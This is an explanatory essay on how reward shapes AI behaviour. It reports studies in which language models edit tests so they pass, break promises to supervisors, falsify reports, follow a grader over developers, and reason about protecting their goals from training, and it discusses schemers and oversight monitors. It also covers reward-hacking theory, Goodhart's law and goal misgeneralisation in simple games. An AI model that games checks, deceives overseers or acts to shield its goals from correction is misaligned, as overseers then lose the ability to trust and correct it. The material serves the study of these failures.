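By 2026 language models were often cheating on tests, for example by writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. Turner regards this as specification gaming, which means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. A model can do that from habit, without thinking about reward, so cases in which a model reasons about how it will be scored are better evidence of whether it pursues reward.

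Schoen, of the safety lab Apollo Research, and Nitishinskaya, of OpenAI, tracked such reasoning in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). They studied o3, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, during reinforcement learning that was meant to improve its capabilities and came before any safety training. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, such as hidden tests that might run after the model submits its answer.

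Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Over this period, the share of these tests in which o3 wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had included no such tests. Metagaming also rose in tests of engineering skill. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming rose while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the more frequent mentions of graders.

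Later training, including alignment training, reduced metagaming in the log test from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and bad behaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about graders. In a test with an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

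A model's written reasoning is weak evidence of its aims. "To get higher reward, I should do X" could be a loose way of saying "to do well", or a phrase the model picked up in pretraining. The model could also be pursuing reward, either as a means to some other goal or for its own sake. A model can also act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) ran two versions of o3 through tests designed to bring out reward-seeking. The models wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

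Telling a model in the prompt what the grader prefers doesn't solve the problem, because a capable model may suspect it is being tested. When given a prompt in which the grader's preferences conflicted with the user's, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code the user would prefer.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI instead changed the models' background knowledge. They generated thousands of documents, including news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, from an imaginary world in which OpenAI's automatic grader rewards a particular style of code. They then trained a model to predict this text, as in pretraining, so that it would absorb the claim. The documents never showed an AI acting on the claim, because the model might then have simply copied the behaviour.

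Changing one of a model's beliefs isn't enough to show whether it is trying to please the grader. Suppose a model learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and then starts using them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users probably like comprehensions too, as would an agent that treats reward as evidence of what people want. Similarly, in early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, and started using them.

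The researchers therefore put the grader in conflict with someone else. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and another copy on documents that say the reverse. Their summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the grader gap as

grader gap = rate_f(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − rate_f(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

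Here f is a feature of the code, such as comprehensions, and ¬f is its opposite. G is the grader, D is the other party, and rate_f is how often a copy's code has the feature. If one copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time when the grader likes them, and the other copy uses them 30% of the time when the grader dislikes them, the gap is 50 points. The gap would be negative for a model that followed users' preferences over the grader's, and near zero for a model whose code didn't depend on either party's preferences.

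A difference in percentages can make large effects near 0% and 100% look small. For example, a rise from 90% to 99% is only 9 percentage points, but it changes the odds from 9:1 to 99:1. For many comparisons, the researchers therefore used the difference in log-odds, where the log-odds of a rate R are ln[R/(1 − R)].

They measured three choices of coding style with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether a program handles errors gracefully or stops at once. The four parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. The researchers tested four checkpoints of o3, which are versions saved at different points in training. Each checkpoint required 36 trained copies, one for every combination of the six pairs of parties, three features and two directions.

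Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the method, partly because the original model already favoured the grader and the training had moved it towards users.

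### What the copies did

Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the other three parties grew during o3's training. The gaps between those three changed much less. The growth was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on some others, such as multi-step programming exercises, where the probability that the gap between grader and users had grown was only 0.66.

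Højmark and colleagues then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, an agent needs a restricted tool to finish a programming task and can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
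|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing changed little. Learning that the grader rewards honesty almost stopped the behaviour. Either belief made the early checkpoint more honest, perhaps because all the documents discussed honesty. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could falsify a report to regulators.

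These results count against the strongest form of the causal view, on which reward affects behaviour only through the updates it has already caused. The extra training used no rewards, but it changed what the model believed about reward, and the model's behaviour changed with that belief. Earlier rewards may well have caused this sensitivity, as Turner's mechanism allows, but a complete explanation of the late checkpoint's behaviour must also include its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

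The descriptive view gains some support, though the useful description is of the reward the model expects. The grader in the documents was fictional, so no one could have predicted the difference between the two copies from any actual reward function.

The results also create a problem for designers who use reward to communicate their purpose. The late checkpoint had learned from the documents what OpenAI's leadership wanted, but when the grader's preferences differed, it usually followed the grader. A model that treated the grader's rewards only as evidence of its developers' wishes would have followed the leadership.

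Training a model to cheat had a similar effect on coding style. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks that rewarded passing the tests, and both learned to edit the tests. The model based on gpt-oss-120b had an average grader gap on comprehensions of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap for the one based on Kimi K2.5 was 15 points, compared with 2. Redwood already had the impression that the gpt-oss model sought reward more strongly.

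The documents did not mention editing tests, so a habit of editing tests can't explain why these models changed their coding style to suit the grader. This weakens Turner's distinction between specification gaming and caring about reward. The two are still different, but training that rewards one seems to encourage something close to the other.

### Other explanations and limits

The gap might have grown only because the late checkpoint recalls the documents better. It mentioned the documents' contents more often in its reasoning, even when Højmark and colleagues compared answers of similar length. But the gap still grew when they counted only answers that correctly recalled what one of the parties preferred. This check is limited because it kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on ten of the task sets.

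Longer reasoning did not explain the growth either, and the trend was the same in plain percentages as in log-odds. The late checkpoint rated the documents as slightly less realistic than the early one did, by about the same amount for every party. The researchers did not test whether the model would prefer the grader to another authority closely associated with code, such as Python's official style guide.

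The evidence of growth comes from a single training run of one family of models, before safety training, so it doesn't show how the released o3 behaves. Most of the tasks were short. The conclusions about the original models also assume that the extra training changed only the intended beliefs. If the method found no gap in another model, this might only mean that the documents had failed to change its beliefs.

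The study also does not establish why the models follow the grader. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Their "grader" can be a reward model, a test or a monitor. They measured how a model's behavior changes with its beliefs about the grader, and behavior can change in this way even if the model is not pursuing a number in a computer's memory.

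The evidence therefore does not refute Turner's predictions. In the promise test, the agent completes the task by breaking the promise, so the model never has to choose between the task and the reward. One of the team's illustrations comes closer to testing this choice. A user asks for an odd number, and a stray block of data describes a grader that rewards even ones. A late checkpoint answered 4, giving up the user's task for the reward. But this was a single transcript that the researchers picked, and the model did not interfere with the reward signal.

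### Which aims training favours

If several aims produce equally good scores, the scores can't show which of them a model has. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) start from this fact in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. A tendency inside a model gains influence to the extent that its behaviour leads training to strengthen it. They represent this with a causal diagram that runs from the model's actions, through rewards, to its influence in deployment. They then describe three families of motives that would gain the most influence on such a diagram.

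- Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something that leads directly to it, such as reward. A robot of this kind bins cans for the points.
- Schemers want something that being selected would help them achieve later. A robot that wants to fill the world with paperclips might bin cans so that Alice keeps using it.
- Kludges are bundles of narrower motives that together earn full marks in training. A robot might like putting cans in bins, dislike flat batteries and tidy whatever Alice is looking at.

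All three robots could earn the same points from Alice. Her reward function would describe their behaviour in training equally well, but it would describe the aim of only the first. The descriptive view therefore has to separate the claim that reward describes behaviour from the claim that it describes aims. The causal view can account for all three robots, since the rewards produced each one's motives, but it doesn't predict which robot Alice will get.

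Mallen and Shlegeris say this also depends on what they call implicit priors, meaning everything apart from the scores that makes a motive more or less likely. A single general aim may be simpler for a network to represent than a long list of habits. Many different goals could produce a schemer, since almost any long-term goal would give a model a reason to behave well in training. But a schemer also has to work out why reward serves its goal, and training may remove that extra step if it never makes a difference. Pretraining also matters, because current models don't find every trick that would raise their scores and so partly keep the motives they had before.

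The motives developers intend are at a disadvantage whenever the reward is flawed. If Alice's robot can earn more points by refilling the bin, wanting a clean floor no longer earns the most. Mallen and Shlegeris don't think this rules out the intended motives, because training rarely pushes a model to the highest possible score.

One researcher's toy model shows why varied training might favour reward-seeking in particular. Suppose that a model reasons about the grader in a fraction p of its attempts. It earns an average reward of s when it does and l when it relies on skills specific to the task. Its average reward is

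J = ps + (1 − p)l

Suppose a model reasons about the grader with probability p, and earns reward with probability s when it does and l when it doesn't. If one logit controls p and another controls l, the pressure to reason about the grader more often is p(1 − p)(s − l), and the pressure to improve at the task is (1 − p)l(1 − l). When p is 0.01, s is 0.8 and l is 0.5, these are about 0.003 and 0.25. With one kind of task, the model therefore gets better at the task long before it thinks much about the grader, and as l rises towards s, the advantage of thinking about the grader disappears.

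Now suppose training includes 100 kinds of task. Each needs its own skill, but the habit of reasoning about the grader carries over to all of them. The pressures towards that habit add up to about 0.3, while the pressure towards each separate skill is still only 0.25. This result assumes that reasoning about the grader helps at first and that it transfers better than ordinary skill. Nobody has yet measured these quantities in the training of a leading model.

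Even a model with a single general aim need not pursue reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes models that pursue a high reward for the current episode, models that pursue a high return on each action, and models that try to keep their influence after training. Developers of language models usually give one reward at the end of an episode, which makes the return on every action equal to the reward for the episode. Behaviour in such training therefore can't distinguish the first two kinds.

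Influence is easier to separate from reward, at least in principle. In Redwood's "honest test", developers truthfully offer a model full control over its own training in a sealed environment. A model that cares only about its current reward should set the reward to the maximum, even if it knows the developers won't release it afterwards, while a model that wants lasting influence should decline. This is close to the choice Turner asks for, but the test works only if the model believes the offer. If developers respond to bad results by training the behaviour away, they may teach the model not to believe such offers, or replace a model that wants reward with one that wants influence.

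### Reflexes and pursuit

The results on graders may not carry over to ordinary work. Højmark and colleagues report that METR, which tests models before release, recorded more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. But a pseudonymous blogger who used the model almost every day for programming wrote in 2026 that it practically never cheated in that work. A model that always looked for a grader to satisfy would be hard to work with, because it would waste time searching for hidden answers that don't exist.

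The blogger distinguishes two effects of reward: reflexes and the flexible pursuit of reward. A reflex is a behaviour that stays the same whatever the model learns about its situation. Claude Fable 5, for example, has habits of phrasing that probably scored well with an automatic judge in training. It can explain accurately why a certain phrase annoys a user, then use the phrase again. A model that flexibly pursues reward changes its methods when the situation changes, looking for another way to raise its score if one fails.

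According to the blogger, the faults people notice in everyday use are mostly reflexes, while models pursue reward flexibly in situations that look like graded exercises. The blogger also gave models the same task in two forms. When a program returned a numerical score, the models fixated on the number and found useless ways to raise it. When they received the scoring rules only as a guide to what the blogger wanted, they used better judgement. The blogger presents this comparison as an anecdote and the general claim as a hypothesis to test.

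Reflexes fit the causal view very well, because reward has produced a habit that the model isn't using to get anything. Flexible pursuit is harder to reconcile with that view, because the model has to work out what would earn reward in a new situation.

A researcher whose work the blogger had criticised replied that the argument relied too heavily on personal experience, and that other users regularly see models cheat in ordinary programming. The researcher also doubted that software design was as far from graded training as the blogger thought, because developers probably have models grade such work against written criteria. The researcher added that the contrastive study was meant to show rigorously that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants. The blogger answered that they already agreed on this, and that the blogger's claim was about when models do it. The researcher found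 that claim reasonable but much weaker than what the original essay had implied.

They also disagreed about metagaming. The blogger objected that a prompt doesn't mark where the story of a task ends, so a model has to think about who wrote the prompt just to understand it. The researcher agreed that the field needs better definitions, and pointed out that Schoen and Nitishinskaya had said metagaming isn't harmful in itself.

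The positions are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs, and allow that a model might think about graders in programming tasks but not in ordinary conversation. But it isn't clear that the difference arises because some tasks look like graded exercises. Another commenter suggested that it depends on how long a model works without anyone checking on it. Graded exercises tend to involve long unsupervised runs, while everyday use usually involves frequent contact with a person. An experiment would have to vary the length of unsupervised work separately from whether the task looks graded.

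### Evidence from inside the models

Since 2026 researchers have also looked for signs of graders in models' internal activity. Højmark and colleagues summarise findings from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. In about 5% of a sample of training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, though neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned one. Claude Fable 5 represented easily exploited environments differently from hard-to-exploit ones, and the difference grew over training. When researchers suppressed its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

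Mikulik's argument about the timing of reward left open whether a policy might represent reward and act on it. Fable 5 represents a grader, which helps it score well. This doesn't show that the model wants a high score, because the representation could also help a model with other goals, just as knowing how the examiner marks helps a student who wants to learn the subject.

In October 2026, Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) that another language model, GLM-5.3, occasionally reasons about what training will do to it. For instance, it might consider that a bad action now could be reinforced, making similar actions more likely later. The researchers had not tried to elicit this reasoning, and the tasks mentioned neither training nor future models. Their best guess is that it developed out of metagaming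 and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning.

In the examples Højmark and Newman found, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers shared. They warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to keep them. A model that behaved well in training in order to protect its goals would resemble the agent that avoids a blueberry so that it will go on liking raspberries. When GLM-5.3 reasons this way, it treats reward as Turner does, as something that changes the agent that receives it. It can then choose actions for their effect on its later goals, even if another action would earn more reward.

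## What counts as a mistake when reward and intention differ

A robot that tips out its bin and refills it has done something Alice didn't want, but it isn't obvious what went wrong. Her reward function gives a point for each piece of rubbish that goes into the bin, and the sensor counted the pieces correctly. Alice can call the function "misspecified" only by comparing it with something else, in this case her wish for a clean floor. If she were running a contest for the most rubbish binned in an hour, the same function would be exactly right.

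Misspecification is therefore a relation between a reward function and another standard. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox takes that standard to be a person's preferences. A reward function is perfectly aligned with a person if it ranks outcomes, and gambles over outcomes, in the same order as she does. The gambles are easy to get wrong. Suppose the reward function for a self-driving car gives 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. It ranks the three outcomes sensibly, but it ranks a trip with a 10% chance of a crash above staying parked, because the trip's expected reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. It gives setting off a higher expected reward than staying parked whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six.

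When a trained system does not do what its designer intended, its score helps to show why. The robot that refills its bin scores highly because the reward function, as written, rewards behaviour the designer did not intend. This is specification gaming. A robot that trained only around drinks cans and now ignores paper scores badly, because the function gives a point for paper too. In this case the function matches the intention, but the robot learned something else, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

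### Rewards that count the wrong thing

In one of Knox's examples, an agent on a grid has to reach a goal square as quickly as possible, and rewards are not discounted. A reward of −1 per step works, as it did for Sutton and Barto's maze robot. A reward of 1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step fails, though it looks reasonable, because the return is then the number of steps towards the goal. An agent that starts three squares away earns 3 by going straight there. If it steps back and forth instead, every second step earns another point, so it does best by never arriving.

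The designer could close this loophole by giving 0 for a step towards the goal and −1 for any other. The shortest route then scores 0. But she has written her beliefs about the route into the function. If somebody moves the goal, or if she was wrong about which steps lead to it, the function will penalise the right moves. If she instead gives −1 for every step, she doesn't need to know the route.

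Knox and his colleagues also checked published reward functions for self-driving cars. They compared a car that drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine functions they could analyse gave the crash the higher return. This happens easily when a function rewards progress. For example, a car that earns 1 point for each of four stretches of road and loses 1 point for crashing gets 3 points, while the parked car gets 0.

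Such errors may survive partly because of how people design rewards. In a survey of 24 experts, 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error, changing it until the trained agent behaved well. This tests the function and the learning algorithm together, so a function can pass because the algorithm never found the behaviour that would have scored highest. Knox also reports that functions that work best in one training setup can be suboptimal in another.

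### How rarely a proxy is safe

Alice might accept an imperfect function, or proxy, as long as raising the robot's score never made things worse for her. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this idea into a definition. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the true reward function, and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

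J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no two policies meet this condition, the functions are unhackable. In the paper's example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and its return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans.

| True rewards for attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy rewards | Choices that the two functions rank in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | None |
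| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Attic alone; bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Attic and bedroom; kitchen alone |

A proxy can safely leave out the kitchen in the first row, but not the bedroom as well. It can safely ignore small differences between rooms in the third row, but not in the fourth, where the kitchen matters more. Even an unhackable proxy can be a poor instruction, though. For example, the proxy that leaves out the kitchen in the first row gives the robot no reason to clean it.

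The safe cases disappear if the robot can also act at random. In the first row, for example, one policy might clean the attic half the time and otherwise clean nothing, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The first policy has the higher proxy return (0.5 versus 0) but the lower true return (0.5 versus 1). Skalse and colleagues proved that over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same value.

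The reason lies in the geometry of expected return, which is the sum of the rewards, each weighted by how often the policy takes that action in that state. In the space of these frequencies, expected return rises and falls like height on a hillside with the same slope everywhere. If two reward functions slope in different directions, there is always a change in policy that raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. Such a change exists even among policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy. The result doesn't apply to finite sets of policies, such as those that never act at random. For any true reward function, a finite set with at least two policies that behave differently has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward without treating them all as equal.

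This definition is very strict because it ignores how large a disagreement is and whether training would ever find the policies involved. A dishwashing robot that neglected the dishes and solved climate change would have a low proxy return and a high true return, but nobody needs to worry about training one by accident. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They still argue that if the true function covers everything Alice cares about, a function for a narrow task, such as one that covers only rubbish, will be hackable with respect to it. They therefore suggest treating learned reward functions as aids to training policies that people should check before use, rather than as specifications to optimise.

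A later definition, from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), requires less. A proxy has to correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Suppose the three rooms matter equally and a robot rewarded only for the attic cleans only the attic, for a true return of 1. The robot is reward hacking if the base policy is a human cleaner who averages two rooms a day, but not if the cleaner averages less than one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition because it covers only proxies that are reasonable to optimise. The definition also makes the verdict depend on the base policy, which is one more thing outside the reward function.

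### How often language models game their tasks

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) measures specification gaming in finished language models. It counts an action as gaming if the action scores well on the evaluation but neither developers nor users intended it. The paper introduces eight settings, three of which involve coding.

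| Setting | What counted as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding a link to a rating page from rude customers more often than from friendly ones |
| Data entry | Inventing a summary of an article whose file was empty |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant more often than one that recommends a new Slack assistant |
| Sales | Recording an invalid sale in order to reach a quota |
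| Programming, easy and hard problems (two settings) | Submitting code that passes every test, including one that the researchers had made incorrect |
| Multiple choice with the scoring revealed | Giving a wrong answer because the prompt says it will score highly |
| Multiple choice between two actions | Choosing a misaligned action because it brings a high reward |

Every frontier model in the study gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. These models date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

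The results about training will probably hold for longer. The researchers compared four pairs of open-weight models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model gamed more often in every pair, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 43% in the non-coding settings and 301% in the coding ones. Letting a model reason for longer raised its overall rate of gaming slightly, though the effect varied between settings.

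Whether an action counts as gaming depends on what the user wanted, and some of the prompts left this unclear. The sales prompt told the model that its "top priority" was to reach the quota, and only asked it to "avoid" discounts above 10%. A model that records a sale with a bigger discount could be following its instructions as it understands them. When the researchers explicitly told models not to use the trick, gaming in the sales setting fell to nearly zero, which suggests that the wording explains much of the gaming there. The same kind of instruction made less difference in the programming settings, so unclear wording is a weaker explanation for those. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues accept that they may have missed some ambiguities, but point out that at least one model rarely gamed in most settings.

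The researchers also couldn't determine where the fault began, because they had no access to the frontier models' training. Developers may have accidentally rewarded similar tricks in training, or training on reasoning may have produced a general style of problem-solving that leads to tricks in new settings.

### Why an accurate description can be a bad target

A reward function learned from people's judgments can still have these problems, even if it predicts those judgments well. Its accuracy is an average over the data, while training moves the policy towards whatever has the highest predicted reward.

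Suppose a reward model predicts from photographs the score from 0 to 1 that Alice would give a room. Its data contain 1,000 equally common kinds of room, and it predicts the scores of 999 perfectly. In the other kind, somebody has pushed the rubbish behind a curtain, and the model predicts 1 where Alice would give 0. Its average error is only 0.001. But if the best room would get 0.9 from Alice, a robot that maximises the predicted score will hide the rubbish behind the curtain, and Alice's score will be 0.9 lower than it could have been.

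Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an error-regret mismatch. They proved that a low enough average error guarantees low regret. If the average error over the 1,000 kinds of room were 0.0001, no single prediction could be wrong by more than 0.1, and the robot could lose at most 0.2. But they also proved that for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions allow a mismatch. In the example, making curtained rooms rarer in the data lowers the average error without changing what the robot does. Similar problems remain when developers penalise a policy for moving too far from its starting point, as they commonly do when training language models on human feedback.

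So the same reward model can be a good record of Alice's judgments and a bad target for the robot. This is more of a concern when a reward model is reused, because a new policy may find situations that the old one never reached. McKinney, Duan and colleagues studied failures of this kind in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by training new policies from scratch on learned reward models.

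The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for one version of it, in which optimising a proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it. They found this drop in 19.3% of their experiments, which used small artificial environments with randomly generated rewards. The figure depends on the environments they chose, so it isn't an estimate for real systems.

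Suppose the robot has 60 minutes and can spend x of them on floors and y on desks. Alice values the result at x + 2y, but her proxy is 2x + y. The robot starts with x and y at 0 and keeps changing its schedule in whatever direction raises the proxy fastest. At first it adds two minutes of floors for every minute of desks, which also raises Alice's true reward. The hour is full at 40 minutes of floors and 20 of desks. From then on, the robot can raise the proxy only by moving time from desks to floors. By the time it spends all 60 minutes on floors, the proxy has risen from 100 to 120 and the true reward has fallen from 80 to 60.

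Karwowski and colleagues show that the same thing happens in the space of policies. While the policy is free to move in the proxy's own direction, the true reward rises too, provided the angle θ between the two reward functions is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches the edge of what is possible, it has to turn and move along the edge, and the new direction may lower the true reward. They derive a rule for stopping in time. The designer should stop when

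gain in proxy return per unit of change in behaviour < sin(θ) × the steepest possible gain

In the example, sin(θ) is 0.6 and the steepest possible gain is √5, or about 2.24, so the threshold is about 1.34. The gain is 2.24 until the hour is full and about 0.71 afterwards, so the rule stops the robot at 40 and 20.

This rule prevented the drop in all their experiments, but its caution lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If Alice had cared only about floors, the angle would have been smaller than the one the rule allowed for, and stopping at 40 minutes would have made her lose a third of what the robot could achieve. The rule also requires an upper limit on θ, so the designer needs to know roughly how far her proxy is from what she wants. If she underestimates the distance, she may get no protection.

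### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell offered a more general argument that proxies fail. In their 2020 model, the world has several features that matter, the proxy depends on only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. Optimising the proxy then drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value, because any resources left for those features could raise the proxy instead. If the proxy in the last example had included only floors, rather than desks as well, the robot would have neglected the desks in the same way.

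To show that this is bad, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rely on a condition called compactness, which roughly requires that anyone who keeps trading one feature for another will eventually either run out of resources or fall below any chosen level of true utility. The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is both too weak and too strong.

It is too weak because it shows only that optimisation would turn out badly if some neglected feature could fall far enough. Neth's example has two features, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can be negative. True utility is x + y, and resources limit the world to states where

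2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

A planner who maximises only happiness ends up with no beauty and about 4.25 units of happiness. If the world started with 3 units of each, true utility has fallen from 6 to 4.25. But if it started with 2 of each, true utility has risen from 4 to 4.25, so the crude proxy was better than doing nothing. The condition holds in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. The condition is also too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, and proxies can fail with those functions too.

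Neth proposes two other conditions. Under "minimal balance", the best possible state always includes more than the minimum of some feature that the proxy leaves out, so maximising the proxy never gives the best result. "Actual balance" requires that the present state includes more than the minimum of some omitted feature, and that every possible state with only the minimum of that feature would be worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than they were. A world with 3 units of each feature meets this condition, but a world with 2 of each doesn't.

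These conditions identify the problem more precisely, but actual balance assumes much of what a critic of proxies would want to prove. Knowing that it holds requires knowing that no amount of happiness would make up for losing all beauty, which is a value judgment that has to be made case by case. The results also concern only the end of the process, so they don't show how soon a proxy fails or whether it does any good first. Neth accepts that people sometimes improve things by optimising a proxy.

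Neth argues that consistent preferences are not enough either, because any robot that maximises a proxy has them, including the one that refills its bin.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the standard example of an agent that learned the wrong goal from the right reward. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. All 100,000 computer-generated training levels had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

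To test whether the agent was aiming for the wall or just moving right, the researchers made a wall that it could pass through. It went through all 114 times it reached the wall, which suggests that it had learned to move right. But the part of the network that estimated value gave its highest estimates at the wall, whether or not a coin was there. So the same rewards had produced two different stand-ins for the coin within a single agent.

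A second experiment removed position as a clue. The researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had shown whether colour or shape mattered.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to seek it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that if the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training, the agent learned to find it anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) shows why success rates alone can mislead. An agent trained in the original way got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference could have come from avoiding monsters and lava. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested training methods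 in similar games about a mouse and some cheese, and scored the agents on both the true goal and a wrong one, such as reaching the corner where the cheese used to be. When the agents did badly on the true goal, they did well on the wrong one, so incompetence alone does not explain their failures.

These results come from small networks in simple games and show only that this kind of failure is possible. They also make it hard to say whose fault the failure is. Suppose two designers who both want coins train agents on the same levels with the same random numbers. One writes "10 for reaching the coin" and the other writes "10 for reaching the end of the level". Since the coin is always at the end, both functions give the same rewards in training, and the two agents end up identical. If the agents later run past a coin to the end of a level, the first designer's case is goal misgeneralisation,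 because her function would have given them nothing, while the second's is misspecification, because his function rewards what they did. The cases differ only in how the two functions treat situations that never came up in training.

One can therefore also call the first designer's specification incomplete. Her reward function distinguished coins from the end of the level, but the rewards she delivered did not, and the agent learned only from those rewards. Whether "the reward was right" depends on whether "reward" means the function or the numbers it produced.

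### Where each view puts the fault

The four views of reward disagree about this agent because each compares the reward function with something different. The robot that refills its bin is an example of this disagreement.

| View of reward | The agent that runs past the coin | The robot that refills its bin |
|---|---|---|
| It states the designer's purpose | The agent's behaviour is wrong, because the function rewards only coins | The function is wrong, because it misstates the purpose |
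| It describes behaviour | The function is wrong, because it doesn't fit what the agent does | Nothing is wrong, because the function predicts what the robot does |
| It is only a cause of learning | The designer was wrong about what her training would produce | The designer was wrong about what her training would produce |
| It is evidence about an unstated goal | The agent settled on one of two goals that its evidence supported equally | The robot treated a clue as a definition |

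On the causal view, the training process made no mistake in either case. The updates strengthened whatever had led to reward, and moving right had led to reward in every level. The designer can still be at fault for choosing levels in which moving right always worked. This diagnosis is the most useful one for fixing the agent, since changing 2% of the levels made a large difference and rewriting the reward function would have achieved nothing.

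The evidential view is harder to apply. An agent that considered both goals possible would have a reason to find out which one the designer meant, and we could criticise it for not trying. But an ordinary policy network may not represent any hypotheses about its designer's goal. If it doesn't, saying that it reasoned badly really means that the designer should have built a different kind of agent.

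Langosco and colleagues' definition combines two of the views. They first describe the system by applying Orseau's test of whether it is better described as an agent or a device, and by asking which reward would explain its behaviour. They then count the case as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent earns little of the reward that the designer intended, which treats the intended reward as a standard. An agent that runs past the coin fails by this standard, and the description is needed to distinguish its failure from clumsiness.

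### Outer and inner alignment

Many AI safety researchers now use Hubinger and colleagues' names for the two kinds of gap. Outer alignment is the problem of making the training objective match what the programmers intend. Inner alignment is the problem of making the objective inside the trained system match the training objective. The robot that refills its bin is a failure of outer alignment. The original definition of inner alignment applies only to optimisers, which search internally for high-scoring plans. Many people would call the coin agent a failure of inner alignment, but nobody has shown that it is an optimiser. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralisation can happen in systems that are not optimisers.

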